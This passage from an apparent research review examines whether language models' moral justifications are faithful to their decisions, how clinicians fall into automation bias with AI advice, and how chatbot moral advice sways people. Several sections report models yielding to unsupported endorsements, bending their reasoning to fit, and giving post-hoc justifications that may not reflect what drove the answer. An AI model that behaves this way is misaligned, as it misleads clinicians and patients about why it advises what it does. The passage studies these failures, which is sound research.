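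Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the same answer as the human majority on 88% to 89% of the items, but agreed less on the reasons. Where annotators could select several principles, Machidon and colleagues calculated overlap by dividing the number of principles both annotators selected by the number at least one selected. If a person selects harm and promise-keeping and a model selects harm and respect, they share one of three principles, an overlap of 0.33.

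| Average overlap in principles | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday right and wrong | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |

People's principles overlapped little with one another's, so their low overlap with models' principles is not very surprising. On duties and excuses, a person's principles were only slightly closer to another person's than to a model's. The middle column combines the leading models with four smaller ones, so it does not show how close the leading models alone came to people.

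The stronger evidence is that people and models consistently treated excuses differently. In one item, a driver who is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth replies, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model classified it as morally wrong. Across all such items, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). People selected promise-keeping more than any other principle for these items, and models selected it much less often.

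A nurse might regard a patient's advance directive as something like a promise that the team must keep, while a model's justification for following the directive is the harm of unwanted treatment. Their advice would be the same except in cases where breaking the promise would harm nobody.

The five annotators had a broadly Central European background, so clinicians elsewhere might choose different reasons. Machidon and colleagues stress that they compared stated reasons, not what caused the decisions.

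### Reasons written before and after the answer

Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its answer affects which reasons it gives. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested this on 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. The versions varied the number of people in each group and their age, gender, fitness and social status. Models reasoned step by step before choosing whom to save in one format, and chose first and then explained in the other.

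Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the reasons into 16 types, eight of them consequentialist (about outcomes) and eight deontological (about duties and rules). Its labels agreed fairly well with manual labels on a sample (precision 0.845, recall 0.859). Samway and colleagues then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share.

| | Reasons first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological share | +0.052 | +0.230 |
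| Implied split | 52.6% to 47.4% | 61.5% to 38.5% |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that chains of thought favour deontological principles, while post-hoc explanations shift towards consequentialist ones. The shift is clear, but the average chain of thought was close to evenly split between the two. It leaned deontological when the groups differed in gender (−0.143) and consequentialist when they differed in age (+0.364).

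An ethics tool might display only one of these texts. If it shows explanations written after the answer, doctors may think the model mainly considers benefits. If it shows reasons written before the answer, the same model would seem to give benefits and duties about equal weight. Doctors don't see the prompt that sets the order, so neither text is a good guide to the model's moral outlook.

The choices also changed, so the two kinds of text did not explain the same decisions. If a developer tests a tool that gives its reasons first, then has it answer first so that it responds faster, the changed tool gives different advice from the one tested.

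Models saved the larger group more often in the format where they gave fewer consequentialist reasons. These results are compatible because consequentialist reasons can concern more than the number of lives saved. For example, a model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can cite the doctor's future contribution. Samway and colleagues suspect that models forced to answer first rely more on learned associations with traits such as status, and then construct a justification from consequences. The displayed justification would then be unfaithful, but they offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

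Samway and colleagues also found that reasons given before the choice correlated more strongly with saving the larger group than reasons given afterwards, and they suggest that chains of thought are therefore more faithful. However, the correlation is across models, so it shows only that models that mention the number of lives more often also tend to save more people. It does not show that mentioning the number of lives affected the choice in any particular reply, and they say that they cannot establish causality.

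The deontological lean may not apply to models trained to reason before every answer. In five of six comparisons, the reasoning model gave more consequentialist reasons than its closest ordinary counterpart. The reasoning models averaged about +0.09 and their counterparts about −0.08. Samway and colleagues did not test the reasoning models' final explanations, which may be all that a doctor sees.

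### Endorsements without arguments

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied how models respond to pressure, using a method similar to the planted hints in the faithfulness tests. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options. They then added a note saying that experts or a majority favoured one option, without giving any argument for it. They used three strengths of note and three kinds of prompt, and collected 972,000 responses.

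When given strong notes on factual questions, models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers if the note was right and abandoned 31.8% of their right answers if it was wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell good pressure from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones.

A simpler explanation is that, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark's labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guesses would. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers that are unrelated to the labels, and 500 happen to match. If a note favoring the other option has a 37% chance of changing any answer, whether or not it matches the label, the model will abandon about 185 matching answers and correct about 185 others. The two rates will be equal whether or not the model can judge the merits.

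The low starting score looks suspicious. Kim and Flanigan repeated the analysis on questions where at least seven of the nine models had agreed. Their published counts imply that the models' moral answers to these questions matched the labels only about 51% of the time, compared with 78% for factual questions. When models agree with one another but not with the labels, that suggests a problem with the labels or with the way the researchers turned the items into two options. Machidon and colleagues used hand-picked ETHICS items with new human answers, and the weakest of their seven models matched the majority on 78.5% of them. The finding that moral pressure works equally well in both directions therefore needs to be repeated with questions that models can answer.

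The experiment still shows that a bare endorsement often changes a model's moral answer, regardless of the labels. Writing out reasons does not necessarily make a tool harder to sway. When the models in the experiment were asked for one or two sentences of reasoning first, they abandoned 50.7% of their matching answers under misleading pressure, up from 37.1%. When Kim and Flanigan let GPT-4o reason at length about notes that cited experts, the figure was 56.0%, compared with about 10% without reasoning.

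The study also used a language model to classify 500 chains of thought in which the answer had given way to misleading pressure. In 16.0% of the chains about moral questions, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the answer followed the misleading note. This mismatch between justification and choice is clearer than any in the Kohlberg scores. In 81.6%, the pressure had influenced the reasoning itself. In one such chain, the model argued that staying up late to help a boss is "commonly accepted in professional settings" and therefore morally acceptable.

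A doctor could catch the first kind of failure by comparing the reasoning with the answer, but the second is harder because the reasoning and the answer agree. Kim and Flanigan did not count how many chains of thought mentioned the note's influence, so their percentages do not show how often the reasoning was faithful.

### Moral concepts inside the model

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) changed the activations of 14 downloadable models to test whether moral concepts affect the models' computation. They started from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

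For each foundation, they fed the models about 200 one-sentence scenarios and averaged the activations. They then subtracted the average for contrasting scenarios, such as breaches of convention. The difference is a direction in activation space, roughly the change that distinguishes, for example, a scenario about cruelty from one about bad manners.

These directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled better than chance, but only modestly. Among models given only their initial training on text, a post about authority scored higher on the authority direction than a neutral post about 61% of the time in the median model, where chance would give 50%. For loyalty the figure was 56%.

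Yu and colleagues then added each direction to a model's activations, in varying amounts, while the model rated the moral statements in a questionnaire from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the ratings for that foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. They chose the layer of each model where this worked best, so the figure is a best case.

This is causal evidence, but only about questionnaire ratings. They also measured answers to a questionnaire on personal values and a question on political views, but did not test whether the directions change a verdict on a case or the justification written for it. Adding a direction also shows only that it can change an answer, not that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

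These results count against the strongest reading of "moral ventriloquism", that a model contains only a style of writing. The directions were present before developers trained the models to follow instructions. But a model can contain a concept of care and write about care without the concept having caused the writing.

A similar experiment could test an ethics tool's display. A researcher could look for a direction in the model's activations that represents a patient's right to decide, and weaken it while the model generates advice on the transfusion. If the advice switched to transfusing her, a justification that tracked a factor that affected the advice would no longer cite her rights, whereas one that didn't would still include praise for her autonomy.

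### What the clinical tests measured

In the best-known clinical example, from 2023, Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the case of a woman who declined a caesarean. Meier objected that the reply gave the woman's refusal too little weight. Developers have replaced that version of ChatGPT several times since, so the reply is weak evidence of what a current model would advise.

The criticism also concerns only the text. A paragraph that describes the medical risks at length and mentions the woman's refusal only briefly gives the refusal little weight on the page. This does not show how much the refusal affected the answer, which would take a counterfactual test with many runs to settle. Meier's broader objection that moral reasons do not cause a chatbot's answers would need the same kind of test.

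More recent tests have not measured faithfulness. Mugu and colleagues in 2025 and Mitsuyama and colleagues in 2026 compared models' answers with physicians' or with one another's. The Mount Sinai researchers did change a fact of the case, but their reported result covers only the advice. Mugu and colleagues came closest when they reworded a question about the nine-year-old girl's surgery, but that was a single exchange.

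The slow part of such a test would be reading the justifications and deciding whether each one acknowledges the fact that changed the advice. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Running two versions of each of Mitsuyama and colleagues' 60 dilemmas ten times on five models would take 6,000 replies. Kim and Flanigan paid about $100 in fees for the six of their nine models that they accessed online, which produced most of their 972,000 responses. Those responses were mostly a few words long, and full justifications would cost more per reply, but the total would still be far lower.

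### Judging reasons as well as verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdicts. The toll-booth item shows why. Suppose the driver had said, "No, because I stole this car and it has a prepaid toll pass." Someone who asks whether the excuse is relevant to the duty would now accept it, since a car with a pass doesn't need to stop and pay cash. A model that reacts to the theft might still reject it. Both would have given the same verdict on the original item, so a test that scored only that verdict would not detect the difference in their reasoning.

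But if evaluators judge reasoning by how it reads, they will reward good prose, which even small models now produce. A high mark for a justification helps predict the tool's next verdict only if the justification is connected to how the tool reaches verdicts. Evaluators who accept the argument of Snoswell and colleagues therefore also need to test faithfulness, that is, whether the justification played a part in the decision.

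Whether a model's stated reasons determined its answer matters much less when people use the model only to find considerations they may have missed. An argument's soundness does not depend on its source, so a doctor can weigh each consideration a chatbot offers on its merits, without knowing whether the model's own answer depended on it. She does need to know whether it did if she intends to follow the answer because the reasons look good.

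## Automation bias in clinical decision support

Researchers can tell whether a doctor was right to follow advice only if they know the right answer, so almost all experiments on automation bias use scans, diagnoses or treatment questions with an answer key. None of the experiments below tested an ethics tool, so applying their results to moral advice takes some guesswork.

### How one tool helped and harmed

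Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. After recording an answer, the physician saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that looks up medical sources and cites them, and could then change the first answer. This produced 736 decisions with an answer before and after the advice. The published counts are detailed enough to work out what happened when CORA was right and when it was wrong:

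| | CORA right | CORA wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 644 | 92 | 736 |
| Physician right before advice | 473 (73%) | 48 (52%) | 521 (71%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 6 | 17 | 23 |
| Physician right after advice | 577 (90%) | 31 (34%) | 608 (83%) |

Average accuracy rose from 71% to 83% because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. In the 92 decisions where it was wrong, accuracy fell from 52% to 34%. In a clinic, the 17 patients whose doctors gave up a correct answer after seeing CORA's wrong one would have been better off without the tool, and the 110 corrections would have helped other patients.

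The most direct measure of automation bias is the number of correct judgements that wrong advice overturns, which is 17 here. That is 2.3% of all decisions, 3.3% of those that were right before the advice, and 35% of the 48 in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The 35% best describes how easily wrong advice swayed the physicians, because it could overturn a right answer only in those 48 decisions. The 2.3% describes how often this happened overall with this particular tool. Six other decisions also went from right to wrong, but CORA's answer was correct in those, so bad advice can't have been the reason.

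Researchers can also compare accuracy with wrong advice to accuracy with no advice. On the questions CORA got wrong, physicians' accuracy fell 18 percentage points, from 52% without advice to 34% with it. Comparing wrong advice with right advice gives a larger gap of 56 points (34% against 90%), but that gap includes the benefit of right advice. It also reflects the difficulty of the questions, since the physicians did worse on the ones CORA got wrong even before they saw its answer.

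The opposite error is to reject correct advice. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. In 61 of these (36%), the physician did not adopt the correct answer. A physician who always followed CORA would have scored 87.5%, so the physicians lost more accuracy by ignoring CORA than by trusting it.

Chanda and colleagues report two rates, both ideally 100%. Physicians adopted correct advice in 64.3% of the decisions where they had initially been wrong, and resisted incorrect advice in 64.6% of those where they had initially been right. Someone who always followed the tool would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

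The same habits would do net harm with a worse tool. Suppose a tool was right in only 48 of the decisions physicians got wrong, and wrong in 171 of those they got right. At the same rates, physicians would correct about 31 wrong answers and change about 61 right answers to wrong ones. A gain in average accuracy therefore doesn't show that a hospital's doctors are good at spotting errors.

In 15 of the 17 overturned judgements, the physician thought at least one cited source supported CORA's answer. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, so this does not establish that the citations caused the change.

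### Radiologists and pathologists

Research on automation bias usually starts from two older reviews, both cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Goddard and colleagues (2012) proposed measuring the bias by counting the correct judgements that wrong advice overturns, and the studies they reviewed reported rates of 6% to 11%. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites Lyell and Coiera (2017) for an estimate that erroneous decision support makes a wrong clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would otherwise get 20 of 100 cases wrong, a 26% relative increase would mean about 25 wrong.

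The usual explanation for automation bias is limited attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect in an experiment on mammograms, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

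| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. However, these gaps compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so they probably overstate the harm relative to having no suggestion, as does the 56-point gap in the CORA study. This is less likely to explain the difference between the groups, since all three did about equally well with right suggestions. The experienced radiologists' advantage appeared only when they had to disagree with the supposed AI.

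A smaller study in Sánchez's review concerns errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without an AI that marked suspicious areas. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Because the baseline was reading without AI, the drop can't be explained by the readers lacking the help that correct prompts give. But the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and Sánchez treats the result as only suggestive.

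Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, because a common genetic test needs at least that share of tumour cells to be reliable.

In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the expert moved to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7% of all 560 assessments. That total includes assessments where the expert had been wrong or the AI was right, so the comparable figure for CORA is 2.3%, not 35%.

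The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts followed the AI's advice and moved their estimates across the threshold, they more often ended up on the wrong side. As with METHAD's scores, a small average deviation does not guarantee that estimates fall on the right side of the threshold.

The experts' estimates might also have changed without any advice, because people often give slightly different estimates when they repeat a task. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the 38 could include changes the AI didn't cause. The audit of insurance status described earlier needed reruns of unchanged cases for the same reason.

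Rosbach and colleagues also discuss a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and the expert settles on 30%, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means the expert adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always gives a value between 0 and 1, and found an average of 0.51. It rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 when the experts had ten seconds per image. According to research they cite, people typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, so these experts gave the AI a lot of weight. That is not necessarily a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. But the experts also moved towards the AI when its estimate was poor, though by less.

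### Training, feedback and experience

Training doctors to evaluate AI output is an obvious remedy for automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered prompting and critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. One group was offered unaltered recommendations, while the other group's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to.

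| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference in points | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −11.6 | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −14.4 | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the entire raw loss of 11.6 points came from the three cases with errors, and the loss on those cases would be about 23 points. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

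As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done worse, so the results do not show that the course was useless. Physicians did worse with partly wrong advice than with unaltered advice, but the trial also had no group without ChatGPT. Those given the flawed recommendations may still have done as well as they would have with no AI.

Feedback after each decision might teach people to be more careful. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tried this in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* with 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each participant accepted or rejected 21 AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong, and learned after each one whether it had been correct. Participants rejected 16% of the right recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones,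 even though they rated the wrong ones lower for trust, by an average of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

The feedback did not make participants noticeably more careful. The first wrong recommendation came in the fifth case, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. After learning that it was wrong, participants still accepted 51% of the ten wrong recommendations that followed. The later errors may have been harder to spot, so the comparison is rough. The result is consistent with a larger study by Vinas and colleagues (2026), in which 223 physicians did not learn from contradicting outcomes.

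Experience seems to offer more protection. Pathologists with more years of practice gave the AI somewhat less weight, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with radiology residents, found that more advanced training was strongly protective. The most striking result comes from *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested a tool that underlines signs of autism in a child's records and suggests a diagnosis. When the tool was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time. But the published percentages imply that these figures rest on only four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so at most they justify a larger study.

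If experience with the task protects people from automation bias, it may not help much with ethical advice. Radiologists read thousands of scans, but many doctors rarely face a disputed refusal of treatment. Even after 20 years of practice, a doctor judging whether a frightened patient can decide for herself might be in the position of an inexperienced radiologist.

### When clinicians ignore good advice

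Not every group of clinicians defers to AI. Küper and colleagues (2025) studied 223 dermatologists. According to Choudhury and colleagues, these dermatologists relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice, but they relied little on AI overall and mostly trusted their own judgement. Choudhury and colleagues think their own results may differ because of the participants and the task, since Küper and colleagues tested specialists on images from their own field.

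Physicians' failure to use good advice may also explain a result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty physicians, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The trial did not measure which occurred, so both explanations are hypotheses.

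Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice even after being told it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone or the best clinicians alone.

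This research is compatible with the research on automation bias. The physicians who used CORA failed to adopt correct advice 36% of the time and gave in to wrong advice 35% of the time. A general warning to trust the tool less might reduce their switches to wrong answers, but it would probably also reduce their corrections, which were far more numerous. To do better on both, physicians need a way to tell which advice is wrong.

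The source of the advice may matter less than expected. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. An ethics consultant's mistaken advice might therefore mislead doctors about as much as an ethics tool's would. A fair test of an ethics tool would compare it with both the advice doctors get now and no advice.

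### Judging first, and a traffic light

A simple precaution is to have doctors record their own judgement before they see the advice. Advice that comes first can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Leroy and colleagues' autism tool gave its help before the clinician decided. Accuracy was 57% with the tool and 67% without it, but the study was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

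Evidence that doctors do better when they judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion is limited. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues from the same year, which compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnostic performance over conventional resources. These results do not show that doctors should always judge first, and the physicians working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

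Recording a judgement before seeing a tool's advice doesn't prevent automation bias. Every physician in the CORA study did this, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Judging first could also make doctors more likely to reject correct advice, if committing to an answer makes them reluctant to change it. Its clearest benefit is that a hospital that stores both judgements can later count how often doctors changed their minds after seeing the advice, and in which direction. It can't do this if the advice was on the screen from the start.

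In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) later tested another remedy, a nudge, which is a prompt that influences behaviour without removing any options. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families.

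Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The effect is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much in practice. Because the physicians received both parts together, the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

Besides encouraging doctors to think, the traffic light shows them three other models' assessments of whether the recommendation is right. This should work especially well for planted errors, because the researchers inserted them into one model's advice and the other models were unlikely to make the same ones. Models with similar training are more likely to share ordinary errors.

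Shared errors could be a serious problem for ethical advice. In Machidon and colleagues' comparison of moral reasons, the leading models chose much the same principles, and their choices overlapped far less with people's. Three models might all give a green light to advice that a hospital's ethicists would reject. A red light could still usefully signal a disputed case, as long as doctors don't take a green light as proof that a case is undisputed.

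### From test cases to patients

Most of these studies used short written cases or selected images. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static text rather than consultations that unfold over time. Participants can't question the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for another test. They also know that nobody will be harmed, which may make them less careful than at work. But they have fewer interruptions, and tired doctors with a full waiting room may check less.

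The error rate is also unrealistic. Wrong advice made up 30% of the main set of mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 50% of the flawed group's cases in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, and 52% in the study by Choudhury and colleagues. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the total harm depends on how often errors occur. If wrong advice overturns a third of the correct judgements it contradicts, a tool that contradicts 30% of a doctor's correct judgements would overturn 100 in every 1,000, while one that contradicts 3% would overturn ten.

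That calculation holds only if doctors are equally alert with both tools. They may not be, since someone who has seen 300 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment were meant to build this kind of trust, and years of use might build more. Experiments in which the tool often errs could therefore understate how easily doctors accept a rare error.

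Field data are scarce, but the best are reassuring. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readings. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Cancers found between screenings, which would include many that readers missed, were no more common with AI support (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000). Readers may still have overlooked some cancers because the AI did, but in this programme the gains seem to have outweighed the losses.

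Another trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for automation bias in the physicians' notes. A classifier could not reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The paper describes this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. But the test could easily miss rare errors. If one note in 50 repeated a wrong assessment, the two sets of notes would still look much the same.

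Automation bias sometimes harms patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that computers had misread as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

### Ethical advice without an answer key

Most measures of automation bias require a right answer, and many moral questions have none that everyone accepts. But some do, such as whether to respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion. Researchers could ask doctors about such a case, then show them advice to transfuse the patient, and count every switch to that advice as an overturned correct judgement. But doctors probably have firm views about such a familiar case, so a low rate of switching would be weak evidence about the less familiar cases in which they would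 want advice.

Advice can also rest on a factual mistake, which researchers can mark as wrong even when the ethics are disputed. They could plant mistakes like the one in the Mount Sinai case, where the parents had in fact agreed to the transfusion, and count how many doctors notice that the advice contradicts the notes.

For disputed cases, researchers could randomise the advice. Suppose 200 doctors read about a pregnant woman whose refusal of treatment also endangers her unborn child. Half see advice to treat her, and half see advice to respect her refusal. If 65% of the first group and 35% of the second would treat her, the advice accounts for a difference of 30 percentage points. Researchers can measure this without deciding which advice is right. If there is a right answer, the tool drew one of the groups away from it. If there isn't, the treatment of about 30 in every 100 such patients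 would depend on which advice the tool gave.

The weight of advice can also be measured without knowing the right answer. If a doctor rates a treatment at 0.2 on METHAD's scale, sees a score of 0.7 and moves to 0.4, the doctor has moved 0.2 of the 0.5 between the two ratings, so the weight is 0.4. A high weight is not necessarily an error, because a doctor may reasonably reconsider when a good adviser disagrees. It would be more worrying if doctors gave the same weight to a score from METHAD and to a random number labelled as METHAD's.

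It is unclear whether doctors would follow moral advice more or less readily than diagnostic advice. They may be more confident about their values than about a blurry scan, and more reluctant to let software overrule them. But moral advice is also hard to check. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a clinician can easily verify its output, for example by looking again at a marked spot on a scan, although no trial has tested this. A doctor who checks whether a refusal should prevail has to do most of the moral reasoning she hoped to get help with. Fear of legal trouble for disagreeing with the tool could also push doctors to follow it.

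A clinician misled by a tool would rarely discover the mistake from the patient's outcome. Even with a disease that eventually becomes obvious, clinicians can use a bad tool for a long time without realising it. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't see the overall pattern. If a tool wrongly advises overriding a patient's refusal of treatment, the patient may recover completely, and the recovery will make the decision look right.

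Average accuracy is also a poor summary when errors differ in kind. Suppose a tool leads doctors to respect ten valid refusals they would otherwise have overridden, and to override two they would otherwise have respected. Doctors make eight more correct decisions overall, but two people receive treatment against their will because of the tool. A hospital might still decide to use it, but would need to know about those two cases, which it could not learn from the average.

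Finally, a doctor can follow correct advice and still be misled, as with the hypothetical tool that cites the 71-year-old woman's right to refuse but actually decides by her age. By the measures above, a doctor who accepts the tool's advice shows appropriate reliance because the advice is correct. To find out whether the display had led the doctor to trust the tool too much, researchers would have to test the doctor again with a younger patient who also refuses.

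## How people read scores and justifications, and whether these help them catch errors

Researchers can learn what a display adds by giving people the same advice with different displays and comparing their decisions. In most experiments on moral advice, members of the public judged invented dilemmas. The experiments on clinicians used diagnostic cases with X-rays, not moral questions.

### Opposite advice from the same chatbot

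In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this two weeks after OpenAI released it, starting a new conversation for each question and changing only the wording. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents and showed each one of six such answers before a trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large stranger in front of it. When the answer came from ChatGPT, 63% of participants thought it right to push him if the answer argued for the sacrifice, compared with 25% if it argued against. Among participants who believed the same text came from a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also shifted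 judgements in a version where people only have to switch the trolley to another track.

The gap of 38 percentage points means that at least 38 in every 100 judgements depended on which answer ChatGPT happened to give.

Participants did not notice how much the advice affected them. 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. But the judgements participants thought they would have made without the advice still differed depending on which advice they had read. Only 67% thought other participants would have judged the same way without advice. A hospital therefore can't find out by asking its doctors how much an ethics tool influences them.

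The size of the effect is less certain. As planned, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 participants (41%) who could later identify both the advice and its source. People who ignored the advice were presumably more likely to forget it, so the effect on everyone who read it may be smaller.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's. Some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. People with a stronger fear of being wrong were easier to influence, regardless of how much they trusted AI. A junior doctor who is afraid of making a mistake might therefore follow an ethics tool without trusting it much.

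### Advice with its reasons removed

All of ChatGPT's answers in the 2023 experiment contained arguments, which may have been what convinced people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) by deleting the arguments from some answers and keeping the advice. They analysed 1,269 people's judgements of the bridge dilemma.

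| Source and form of advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |

The reasons did not make either source more influential. The experiment was big enough to make a large increase in influence unlikely. ChatGPT's advice shifted judgements by 11 points less with reasons than without, with a rough 95% interval from 25 points less to 3 points more.

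Participants did find ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with reasons, rating it an average of 3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 3.29 without them. A developer who only asks doctors whether a justification is convincing therefore won't learn whether it affects what they do.

Krügel and colleagues suspect that people accept any advice that relieves them of a painful choice and justify it to themselves afterwards. They point out that people who followed the advice rated identical text as more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT (4.31 with reasons) than to a moral adviser (3.79). They think these people were making up for the chatbot's lack of moral authority. But people may simply expect less of a chatbot and be pleasantly surprised.

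If the finding holds for ethics tools, removing an unfaithful justification would do little to reduce a tool's influence, because the verdict alone would still sway people.

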